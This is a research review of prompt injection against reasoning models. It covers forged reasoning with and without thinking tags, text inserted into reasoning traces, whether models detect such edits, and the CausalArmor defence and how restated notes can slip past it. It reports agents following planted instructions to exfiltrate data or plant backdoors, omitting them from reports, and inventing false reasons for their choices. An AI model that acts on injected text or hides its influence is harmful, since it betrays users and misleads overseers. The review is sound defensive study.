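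## Whether the same text does more when it is placed in, or dressed as, reasoning

If the trace only reflects an influence already at work, an instruction should have the same effect whether it appears on a web page or in the model's notes. Researchers have tested this by moving text into the trace and by making outside text look like reasoning without moving it. Several papers call both kinds of experiment "thought injection", which obscures this important difference.

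An attacker imitates a model's reasoning by writing fake reasoning into a document. An experimenter inserts text into the model's trace with a prefill. A model restates a page when it repeats part of it unprompted. Someone who writes a web page can imitate reasoning but can't insert text into the trace, and can only hope that the model restates the page. The mustard note is a restatement, so experiments on imitation and insertion are only indirect evidence about it.

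### Imitation with and without thinking tags

Ye and colleagues argue that models recognise reasoning much more by its style than by its tags. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* describes two tests of this idea on newer open models, in which researchers planted fake reasoning and, in half of the runs, typed thinking tags around it.

In the first test, the system prompt of a financial assistant contained 150 invented customer records and rules against sharing them. The researchers, acting as the user, sent 100 short passages of fake reasoning, each followed by a request for the data. They ran every passage ten times with tags and ten times without. An attempt succeeded if any complete entry, such as an account number, appeared in the model's output.

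| Model | Success without tags | Success with tags |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |

The tags more than tripled the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash and made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. About a fifth of the leaks counted as successes appeared only in the reasoning, where a model might quote a record while deciding to withhold it. The effect of the tags is clearer without those cases. Based on the published shares, the rates would be about 2.7% without tags and 11.5% with them on GLM-5.3-Flash, and 6.5% and 11.7% on Qwen3.8-27B.

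In the second test, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.5 acted as agents and had to summarise a business document in which the researchers had planted a malicious task. The task was either to open a remote connection through which the attacker could read secrets or to add a backdoor (a hidden way in) to a software project. The researchers wrote each task in three voices: a user setting out the steps as a security exercise, the target model's own reasoning from when it was openly asked to do the task, and the other model's reasoning. They ran each combination 50 times.

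| Target and voice | Connection, tags | Connection, no tags | Backdoor, tags | Backdoor, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, own voice | 42% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GLM's voice | 20% | 6% | 14% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2, own voice | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, MiniMax's voice | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Either target, user's voice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both style and tags affected the attack on MiniMax-M2.5, so the claim that only style matters is wrong for this model. Adding tags to the same words in the model's own voice made the attack about five times as successful. Without tags, text in that voice still worked in 9 of 100 runs. Tags did not help text in the user's voice, which failed in all 200 tagged runs.

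The comparison between voices is less well controlled than the comparison between tags, because a passage in the target's own voice also contained the target's own plan for the task, which may have been easier for it to carry out. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest swapping voices and plans in a later test. Ye and colleagues controlled for style better by rewriting their forgeries in ordinary prose while keeping the argument.

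The two papers also tested different kinds of tags. In the agent test, the attacker's tags were inside a document that the agent had opened with a tool. Ye and colleagues focused mainly on the genuine role tags that the software puts around a whole message. The MiniMax result supports their point that a genuine tag gives little protection, since the document's origin didn't stop the attack. It also shows that a fake tag can make an imitation more convincing. GLM-5.3-Flash was the model most sensitive to these tags in the first test, even though, according to the paper, it no longer uses them to mark its own reasoning. This suggests that models may treat such tags as a feature of style.

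The voice also affected whether agents told the user about the planted text. The final answer left the text out in 0% to 18% of runs, depending on the combination, when it was in the user's voice, and in 22% to 100% when it was in a reasoning voice. Tags had a less consistent effect. Adding them raised the omission rate from 22% to 92% when text in MiniMax's voice was planted for GLM-5.2 in the connection task, but lowered it from 91% to 80% when text in GLM's voice was planted for MiniMax-M2.5.

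These results show that the form of outside text matters. They don't separate runs in which the agent restated the planted reasoning from runs in which it acted on the document directly, so they don't show what happens when a model repeats the text.

### Inserting a decision into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put text directly into the reasoning trace. They gave three open models 50 requests for lists with one predictable entry. For example, the models almost always included Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then began the trace with a first-person hint to leave that entry out. The reason given in the hint was either plausible (for Einstein, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name) or extreme (hatred of humans).

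Each model answered every request 100 times without a hint, 100 times with the plausible hint and 100 times with the extreme one, for 45,000 answers in total. The researchers also asked the models why they had left the entry out. A reply counted as an admission only if it gave the hint's reason and presented that reason as the model's own.

| Model | Entry included, no hint | Entry included, plausible hint | Entry included, extreme hint | Admitted plausible hint | Admitted extreme hint |
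|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

These drops are far too large for a trace that merely reports a decision. The experiment had no neutral sentence for comparison, but an unrelated remark would be very unlikely to remove Einstein from the list. The results are less applicable to prompt injection because the context contained no web page or email, and each hint was a finished decision with a reason attached. The experiment shows how strongly an adopted plan can influence the model once it is in the trace, but not how often a model would adopt such a plan from a page.

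When models didn't admit the hint's influence, they often made up another reason, such as a preference for scientists from a range of fields. As a check, the researchers inserted a true reason to leave out Newton, that he lived in an earlier century, and the models gave that reason more than 95% of the time, so the scoring can detect an admission. But a model could give that reason without consulting its trace, so the check doesn't show that the models could recall the hints.

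The paper is also inconsistent about when the researchers asked the question. According to one passage, they asked only when the entry had disappeared; according to another, they asked after all 30,000 answers with a hint. If they asked every time, DeepSeek-R1's admission rates would be too low, because many of its lists still included the entry. Even so, most of the rates are low enough that asking an agent why it bought mustard would be a poor way to learn whether its notes had influenced it.

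### The same words in the prompt and in the trace

An appendix to the paper directly compares putting a hint in the user's message, the system prompt and the reasoning trace, but with only one model and one question. Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and used an extreme hint against Lincoln. Lincoln disappeared from the list in all three cases, so the example can't show that one place has more influence than another.

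The hint's location did change whom the model credited with the decision. When the hint was in the user's message, the model wrote that the user wanted Lincoln left out, although the hint said that this was not the user's request. When the hint was in the system prompt, the model attributed it to "the assistant's think section". The model treated the decision as its own only when the hint was in the trace. Moving text into the trace can therefore change who the model seems to think wrote it, as the theory of role confusion predicts, without visibly changing what the model does.

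*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) has a larger comparison, using an instruction that the model was supposed to follow. Four open models received a task along with data that contained an unrelated instruction. The researchers added the instruction being tested, a reminder to follow only the task, to the prompt, the start of the trace, or both. The table gives the share of unrelated instructions that the models ignored.

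| Model | No reminder | Prompt only | Trace only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

The reminder worked better in the reasoning trace than in the prompt on two models, worse on one, and equally well on the fourth. This gives little support to the idea that text always has more influence in the trace. Adding the reminder to the trace when it was already in the prompt helped all four models, by 3 to 20 percentage points. So repeating an instruction in the trace can strengthen it, even if a single copy works no better there than in the prompt.

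On a separate test of harmful requests, it made little difference whether the inserted sentence addressed the model as "you" or used "I". Ye and colleagues similarly found that replacing "we" and "us" in their forgeries had little effect. If voice matters, it evidently involves more than pronouns. The inserted sentence worked better at the start of the trace than in the middle or at the end, perhaps because the model had already committed to an answer by then.

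### Recovering from foreign thoughts

A model might recognise foreign text as useless when reading it in a prompt, but still follow the same text when it appears in the reasoning trace. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, using four kinds of reasoning: empty rambling, solutions to an unrelated question, solutions to a slightly altered version of the question, and incorrect solutions to the right question.

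Yang and colleagues first showed each passage to open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and asked whether it helped with the question. The models correctly rejected most passages, though they had great difficulty spotting incorrect solutions. They then inserted the same passages at the start of the models' reasoning traces and let the models continue reasoning, so that they could change course. Every kind of passage reduced accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original level.

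With short passages about unrelated questions, the smallest model scored about 1.3 times as high as the largest, although larger models were better at identifying such passages. The researchers read 30 failures by the largest model and found that it had continued the unrelated line of thought in 28 of them. It went back over its reasoning in 29 of the 30, but only to check details of the wrong problem. In 16 of 30 successful runs, it detected that it was working on a different question.

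An instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by only −5 to +2 percentage points. Ending the passage with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect solutions and complete solutions to altered questions, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. Even so, the models scored well below their accuracy without the inserted text.

The gap between recognising a passage and recovering from it doesn't isolate the effect of the trace, because the task changed too. The models had to judge the passage in the first test and solve the problem in the second. Similarly, a model that reads a suspicious page while working on a recipe isn't looking for an injection. The experiment does show that being able to recognise foreign text doesn't help a model unless it does so at the right moment.

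The same paper includes an attack placed in either the trace or the user's message. In the first case, the user asked a harmless question, and the researchers inserted a harmful question and a short plan for answering it into the trace. In the second, the user's message contained the harmful question and a nearly identical plan. Among the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output), larger ones resisted better when the attack was in the message, but worse when it was in the trace. The comparison isn't clean, because the user asked for something harmful only in the second case.

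von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found much better recovery. They took correct traces from nine open models of up to 32 billion parameters and cut each trace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. In most conditions they changed only the last remaining step, and then let the model that had written the trace continue it. The changes included a false fact, a wrong step, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. The models usually still reached the right answer, with nearly perfect scores in most cases. Larger models generally did better, and early changes did more harm.

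Recovering from irrelevant or misleading text sometimes made the rest of the trace more than three times as long. Phrases of doubt such as "wait" seemed to help the models recover. When the researchers paraphrased a whole trace without changing its meaning, the models expressed less doubt and got fewer answers right.

von Recum and colleagues call the design used by Yang and colleagues less realistic, because it contains none of the model's own reasoning. This probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that has already made progress on the right problem has something to return to when one step goes wrong, and a model whose entire trace concerns photosynthesis does not. The choice of problems also matters, because von Recum and colleagues used only ones that every model had already solved.

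An agent falls somewhere between the two cases. It usually has a clear task before it opens a web page, but it may restate the page near the start of its next round of reasoning, when it has little new work to return to. The robustness results may also apply more to odd or mistaken steps than to mustard on a shopping list. A Wikipedia paragraph in the middle of a calculation has no bearing on the answer, while an extra item is easy to add to the list without disrupting the task.

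### Adding text to the trace while the source stays in place

Measuring the effect of restating requires changing the trace while keeping the source the same. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* does this with user instructions. For example, if the user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, the researchers began the trace with a first-person reminder to avoid commas. The user's instruction was in the context with or without the reminder. Adding the reminder raised the share of answers that met all the user's requirements by 3 to 7 percentage points on the four models.

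This restatement, phrased as an adopted plan, made the models more likely to comply. However, the experiment didn't compare it with a neutral sentence, and the models had every reason to obey the user. The result shows that restating can strengthen an instruction a model already accepts, but this may not apply to an instruction it has been trained to distrust.

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking ReAct Agents*, tested agents that alternated written thoughts with tool calls. The researchers planted a hostile instruction in a tool's output, and in some runs they also inserted a thought that adopted the instruction as the agent's next step.

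| Model | Instruction only | Instruction and inserted thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 30.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70.5% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3 | 57.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 95.4% |
| Average | 41.9% | 87.8% |

Nakash and colleagues conclude that these agents do most of their checking while writing a thought, and seldom reconsider once a thought contains an action. The numbers fit this explanation. If agents acted on the instruction only after adopting it, and then did so 87.8% of the time, they would have to adopt it in about 48% of ordinary runs to give an average of 41.9%. The ordinary runs are therefore a mixture of runs with and without a restatement, because an agent could adopt the instruction by itself.

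The inserted thought also expressed an intention to carry out the instruction, rather than only repeating it. A variation in the same study suggests that accepting any request from the source may be enough to raise the attack's success. The researchers added a harmless request, such as a sum, before the malicious one, which raised average success to 81.8%. When they also inserted a thought that adopted only the harmless request, success rose to 93.0%. A thought that adopted both requests raised it to 97.1%. Most of the increase from 81.8% to 97.1% therefore occurred even when the inserted thought didn't mention the malicious request.

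The pattern didn't hold for attacks that stole data. There, the thought about the harmless request lowered average success from 80.2% to 76.2%, while the thought that adopted both raised it to 95.4%. The results also varied by model, and the models are old by current standards. The rates exclude responses in an invalid format, which made up nearly half of Llama 3.1's responses to the plain instruction, so a change in which responses counted could have affected that model's comparison.

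*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring the effect of a restatement. It studied tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool that an agent can use. In this case, the description told the agent to call the attacker's tool whenever a certain kind of damaged text appeared. The researchers made the text appear at different points in a 20-step task. Larger models sometimes called the tool early in the task but almost never later. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, failed to call it even early on.

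The researchers then started the agent's reasoning with a few words noting the damaged text and left the rest of the context unchanged. The attack succeeded much more often. Even at the point in the task where it was least successful, Qwen-2.5-7B called the attacker's tool about 90% of the time, up from almost never. Three neutral openings in the same style did not consistently raise the success rate.

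This design has most of what a test of restatement needs. The poisoned description and the damaged text stayed in place, the experimenters chose what went into the trace, and a neutral sentence replaced the cue in the control runs. The cue contained no approval of the attack and no order to call the tool. The result is hard to explain if the trace has no influence of its own. The copying view explains it more easily, since the cue put the relevant fact right next to the decision.

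However, the cue restated the condition for following the instruction, not the instruction itself. Suppose a page tells an agent to add mustard to any shopping list it makes, and many steps later the agent begins its reasoning with "Since I'm making a shopping list". That phrase might help it find the old instruction, but it doesn't include the request for mustard. Restating the instruction could have a stronger effect, or it could make the model notice that the request is suspicious.

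There is also a simpler explanation. The agent had only two tools, a search tool and the attacker's, which claimed to translate damaged text. An agent that starts by noting damaged text might reasonably choose the attacker's tool even if the tool's description didn't instruct it to. A control with the same cue and an ordinary description would test this and fill in the missing bottom row of the mustard table.

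Zhou and colleagues then designed planted text that made the agent write a similar cue itself. In five tasks with Qwen-2.5-7B, this attack's lowest success rate was 65% to 80%, depending on the task, compared with 0% for the original version. An attacker may therefore be able to induce a useful restatement without access to the trace. But the planted text changed along with the reasoning, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the cue alone.

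The table sorts these experiments by situation and shows which of them kept an outside source in the context.

| Situation | Experiment | Outside source in context | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Ye and colleagues, forged reasoning | Attacker's text | Style of the source |
| Imitation | *I Think, Therefore I Attack* | Attacker's text | Voice and tags of the source |
| Insertion | Hao and colleagues, main test | None | A decision at the start of the trace |
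| Insertion | Yang and colleagues, recovery test | None | A foreign opening to the trace |
| Insertion | von Recum and colleagues | None | Usually one step within the trace |
| Insertion | *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* | Trusted instruction | A restatement as a plan |
| Insertion | Nakash and colleagues | Hostile instruction | A thought adopting the instruction |
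| Insertion | Zhou and colleagues, cue test | Hostile instruction | A note that its condition applies |
| Unprompted restatement | Zhou and colleagues, full attack | Hostile instruction | Planted text and the agent's own cue |

No published study seems to vary only an unprompted restatement while a hostile instruction stays in place. No insertion experiment seems to add a bare attributed report, such as "the page says to add mustard", and compare it with a neutral sentence.

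Numbers from insertion experiments can't safely fill this gap. Insertion can have too little effect. In the blackmail scenarios that Macar and colleagues studied, 24.5% of handwritten sentences left the nearby reasoning visibly unchanged, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. Insertion can also have too much effect, because it forces the model into a decision it would seldom have reached. For example, a model might react strongly when someone inserts "I must avoid Einstein" into its reasoning, but that sentence poses little danger if the model never writes it by itself.

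## Whether models can tell their own reasoning from inserted text

Text inserted into a reasoning trace can steer a model, and the model seldom reports the influence afterwards. This would matter less if the model could recognise the text as foreign, because it could then give the text less weight than its own reasoning. A developer could also tell the model to watch for inserted text, but the warning won't help if the model can't tell the difference. This ability also affects how to interpret insertion experiments, because a model that detects an edit may treat the inserted sentence differently from its own.

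### Edited thoughts about everyday preferences

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked eight models questions such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. They chose trivial subjects because a model might reject a harmful passage for its content without noticing that someone else had put it there. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings, which left 652 of 1,527 for Claude Opus 4.5.

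In one version of the test, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a passage that leaned towards one option and broke off mid-sentence. The model continued the reasoning and gave its answer. In two other versions, they inserted roughly the first 25 words of the answer, or a complete earlier reply. They then asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its previous content. It had to reply "me" or "not me" immediately.

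In the first tests, each model wrote, on request, the passages used to test it. When the passages argued against its usual preference, Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the edited thoughts, 35% of the edited answers and 9% of the invented earlier replies, with no false alarms on untouched text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the edited thoughts and 66% of the edited answers, and its false alarm rate never exceeded 4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance, though Gemini 3 Flash raised false alarms on 7.9% of its untouched reasoning. The other four models almost never detected tampering.

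Wang and colleagues then had other models rephrase the passages while keeping the argument the same. This multiplied the odds of detection by about 5 for Opus, 6 for Sonnet and 23 for Haiku, and made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Giving the writer five of the target's real answers to imitate reduced detection of edited thoughts from 34% to 6% for Opus and from 89% to 4% for Sonnet. The Claude models evidently relied heavily on style to recognize text that wasn't theirs.

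The researchers also rewrote the passages in absurd styles. The table gives the share each model caught across all three kinds of insertion.

| Model | Pirate dialect | Cute internet baby talk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7% | 91.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4% | 42.7% |
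| Qwen3-coder | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 7.5% |

The wording of the question also mattered a lot. Opus 4.5 did better when it could reason before answering or when the question explained how such insertions work, and worse when the question didn't mention an attack. With the most effective wording, it caught 95% of the edited thoughts.

The result for thoughts has a weakness. Claude models don't accept insertions into their hidden reasoning, so the researchers put a visible thinking block in the reply. Of Opus's explanations for suspecting edited thoughts, 97% cited an odd structure, mostly that block. But the block probably doesn't fully account for Opus's suspicions, because some of the published untouched replies contain the same kind of block and Opus raised no false alarms under the standard question.

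### Noticing an insertion and resisting it

Recognizing inserted text would correct a model's misplaced trust in it only if the recognition changed what the model did. When one of its thoughts had been edited, Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position 49% of the time, but in about half of those cases it then said it had written everything itself. In another 11% of all cases, it identified the tampering but had still followed the inserted text.

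Rephrasing by another model made Opus much more likely to notice an insertion but had almost no effect on whether it resisted. Resistance depended mainly on whether the passage argued against the model's usual preference. So a model that resists inserted text may simply disagree with it, and a request for mustard gives it much less to disagree with. On questions about ethics and AI safety, Opus resisted 87% of the edited thoughts, but its ability to identify them fell nearly to chance. It called the inserted position a loaded question or its own mistake.

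Models also seldom mention tampering unprompted. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant reply in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. That includes Claude Opus 4.6, which could distinguish replaced replies from original ones fairly well when asked to rate them (AUROC 0.80). On transcripts of coding work, however, it labeled nearly everything as not its own, including most of its own successful runs.

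In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four large open models real reasoning traces for science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They altered half of the traces and told the models that someone might have changed them. The models' accuracy at detecting changes was mostly only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. On two of the three question sets, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace. Without the warning, models performed at chance.

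The models were best at detecting a sentence about the Amazon rainforest inserted into unrelated reasoning. When told that their trace contained an inserted step, they identified it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on the general knowledge questions. They identified paraphrased or deleted steps only a few per cent of the time. When the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, detection fell below chance. A sentence about mustard inserted into reasoning about a shopping list is more like this relevant sentence than the one about the rainforest.

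The models were also about as good at spotting edits in another model's reasoning as in their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models detect oddities in reasoning generally and have no special knowledge of how they reason. Closed models may do better, since the Claude models did in the preference test, but most closed models don't allow the insertions this experiment requires.

### Checking a word against an earlier intention

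A model could also recognise inserted text, whatever its style, by comparing it with what it had been about to write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's models for this ability. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say which word came to mind. He then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident.

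Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added the concept of bread to the model's hidden states as it read the sentence, before the inserted word appeared. The model often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind. As a control, Lindsey also tried adding the concept of a different word, to check that the effect depended on a match with the inserted word. Adding the concept of bread after the inserted word, during the follow-up question, didn't have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on its internal state from before the word, as well as on the text.

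The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models. Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable. In a related test, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named a concept added to its hidden states only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and strength.

The manipulated version of the experiment is more relevant to restated text. A recipe page that mentions mustard presumably puts the concept into the model's hidden states before the model writes its notes, without any tampering. When the model then writes "mustard" and compares it with its earlier state, the two match, so the check that exposed "bread" would not flag "mustard".

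A model may also have more information about an intervention than is clear from its answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept to the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first part of a conversation, without changing the text. They stopped before asking the model whether anyone had added one. When the prompt included only an accurate description of the method, the model assigned "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an intervention and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%.

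The researchers also read off a provisional answer at each of the model's 64 layers. After an intervention, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. So a model's denial doesn't rule out a trace of the intervention inside it. But the signal is hard to use. The explanatory document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, and adding a concept also made the Qwen model more likely to answer "yes" to some confusing factual questions. The researchers didn't insert any text, so the experiment can't show whether inserted sentences leave a similar signal.

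### A warning about forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues described a quick experiment in a forum comment. They added a system prompt warning models to look out for fabricated or manipulative user messages, particularly fake reasoning, and repeated their forgery attack on another set of harmful requests.

| Model | Attack success without warning | Attack success with warning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 96% | 96% |
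| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 83% |

The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still failed to recognise the forgery. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a failure of perception, in which the models accepted the rule but couldn't tell that it applied to the forged text. This interpretation fits the traces, but testing one wording on three models from 2025 can't show that warnings in general are useless. Warnings also had little effect after Ou planted a concept directly in a model's activations.

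A warning worked much better in the preference test. Wang and colleagues told Opus 4.5 in advance that some of its content might come from someone else and that it should refuse to be steered by such content. Detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. The warning also made Opus more likely to abandon an earlier reply that nobody had touched, from 1% to 12% of the time. Opus could already recognise some of the insertions without the warning, which may be why the warning helped. But the two tests also differ in where the inserted text appeared and what it asked for, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that ability.

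### Who wrote the sentence, and where its content came from

Even perfect recognition of inserted text wouldn't solve the problem of restatement. When an agent reads the recipe page and writes "I need to add mustard", nobody has tampered with its reasoning. The model wrote that sentence itself, so it should answer "me" if asked to label it "me" or "not me", and a detector that flagged it as inserted would be wrong.

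The model would instead have to identify the page as the source of the idea of adding mustard. Authorship is who produced the words, and origin is where their content came from. The attacker is both the author and the origin of a forged thought, but when the model restates the attacker's text, the model becomes the author while the attacker remains the origin. A warning about forged reasoning therefore directs the model to check authorship when it needs to check origin. If the warning has any effect on a restatement, it might even make the model more likely to trust it, because the model would check the sentence and correctly identify it as its own.

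In psychology, source memory is the ability to remember where information came from. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) reports the closest direct test of it in language models. The study tested six open models on pairs of related words. In half of the trials, the user supplied both words and the model repeated the second. In the other half, the user supplied only the first word and the model came up with a related second word. The model later had to say whether each second word had come from outside or from itself.

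This experiment is unusually relevant because the model repeated words the user had supplied, which made each repetition a small verbatim restatement. A model that relied only on whether it had written a word would attribute these words to itself.

When the question came straight away, every model correctly identified all the words it had made up. Most also did well on words they had copied correctly. Gemma 3 12B was an exception, identifying only 54% of these when the question came in a separate message.

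In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the repeated words to the user, which looks respectable until one sees that they also attributed 62% of their own words to the user. A standard measure corrects for this kind of bias:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of its own words that a model labels as its own, $F$ is the share of repeated words that it wrongly labels as its own, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A model that can't tell the two apart scores zero, and most scored about that. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception, at 2.0 with 10 pairs and 1.6 with 20.

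Telling the models after each answer whether they were right brought average accuracy to about 57% for both kinds of word, but Gemma 3 12B began to reverse its answers systematically. After the delay, a model's stated confidence gave almost no indication of whether its answer was correct.

These failures are striking because the context was supposed to contain the whole exchange, so a model could have checked who supplied each word. However, the researchers left the context length at their software's default. If that was too short for the longer conversations, some early words may have dropped out.

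*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) lists the failure to attribute content to its source as an inherent limitation of language models. Llama 3.3 70B's score is a reason to doubt that this limitation is inherent, and much newer models may do far better. Ranjan and colleagues also tested only single words and two possible sources. They note that they did not test retrieved documents or tool outputs, which prompt injections use.

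Even if a model correctly remembers where a claim came from, that memory helps only if it affects the model's decision. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that an agent responded the same way to an assertion in its memory whether the assertion was unattributed, attributed or given a forged authoritative source. Its response depended instead on how certain the wording sounded. An agent could therefore keep the words "the page says" in its notes and still give the claim too much weight.

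No published experiment seems to test whether an agent, when asked some steps after reading a web page, can tell if an item in its notes came from the user, the page or its own reasoning. Such a test should include all three forms of restatement. An attributed report names the source, so asking about it tests little more than reading. An adopted plan doesn't name the source, so the model would have to look back and find that mustard appears on the page but not in the user's request. The question might itself prompt the model to look back, so the experimenter would also need runs without the question, to see whether the agent checks the source before it saves the list.

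## Whether a restatement keeps an attack alive after its source is removed

If an agent doesn't notice that an item in its notes came from a web page, software might protect it by deleting the hostile passage. In the mustard example, the software would delete the request from the recipe page after the agent had read it. But the agent may already have written "I need to add mustard", which stays in the context and can affect every later step. The residual effect is any influence that sentence still has, shown in the bottom row of the invented mustard table.

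A filter that cleans every page before the agent reads it would prevent such notes, but it has to run all the time. Waiting until the agent is about to do something risky takes less computation, but by then the agent may have reasoned about the hostile text over several turns. *CausalArmor*, an ICML paper by Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), describes a defence that waits until that point, then removes both the hostile passage and the reasoning that followed it.

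### Measuring which text supports an action

CausalArmor checks only privileged actions, such as writing files, sending messages or running code. When the agent proposes such an action $Y$, the software measures how much the user's request $U$ and each untrusted span $S$ support it. Each span is the result of one tool call. The measure is leave-one-out attribution:

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

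Here $C$ is the whole context and $C \setminus X$ is the context with part $X$ deleted. A positive value means that $X$ makes the action more likely. Long actions tend to produce larger differences, so the software divides by the number of tokens in the action, which gives $\bar\Delta_X(Y) = \Delta_X(Y)/|Y|$. It then flags a tool result if

$$\bar\Delta_S(Y) > \bar\Delta_U(Y) - \tau$$

At the default setting, $\tau = 0$, the software flags any tool result that supports the action more than the user's request does. It flags more results as $\tau$ increases, and flags all of them when $\tau$ is very high.

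Most closed models don't provide the probability of a given text, so Kim and colleagues score with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, which can process the full context and all the shortened versions in one batch. This assumes that the small model depends on the same passages as the agent's model. They could check this only indirectly, and found that scoring with models of more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks on Gemini 3 Pro.

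Suppose the shopping agent proposes a 10-token call that adds mustard to the list. The table gives invented log-probabilities for that call in two cases. In the second case, the agent had written "I need to add mustard" in an earlier turn.

| Context | No earlier note | With earlier note |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −5 | −2 |
| User's request deleted | −7 | −5 |
| Page deleted | −20 | −4 |
| Page and any note deleted | −20 | −20 |

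Without the note, the user's request scores (−5 + 7)/10 = 0.2 and the page scores (−5 + 20)/10 = 1.5, so the software flags the page. With the note, the request scores 0.3 and the page only 0.2, so the software lets the call through. The page caused the note, but once the note exists, deleting the page makes little difference to the call. Deleting the page and the note together would give a score of 1.8. Raising $\tau$ to 0.2 would also make the software flag the page, because the page's score would then have to exceed only 0.1.

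A test that deletes one passage at a time can therefore miss the source of an attack when a restatement of it remains in the context. CausalArmor reduces this risk by scoring the current turn's reasoning together with the call, since that reasoning would also be unlikely without the page. However, notes from earlier turns remain in the context, and the test doesn't check whether they caused the call. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss effects that appear only when several spans change together. Their low attack success rates suggest that such misses were rare in their benchmark, but an attacker could try to make them common.

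### Cleaning the page and masking the notes

Once CausalArmor has flagged a tool result, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrites it to remove instructions while keeping relevant facts. Gemini receives the user's request and information about the tool the agent wants to call. Next, CausalArmor replaces the agent's reasoning in every turn after the earliest flagged result with a placeholder, such as "[Reasoning redacted for security]". The agent then chooses its action again.

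This masking removes good reasoning along with bad. The shopping agent would lose its calculations about lentils as well as its note about mustard. In the paper's example, earlier tool calls and their results remain, so the agent can still see its actions but not its reasons for them.

Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds during a task:

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \leq T \cdot M \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$$

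$T$ is the number of steps and $M$ is the number of malicious actions available. $\beta$ is the agent's preference, measured in log-probability, for the user's intended action over a malicious one when the cleaned text is left out. $\gamma$ is how much the cleaned text adds to this preference.

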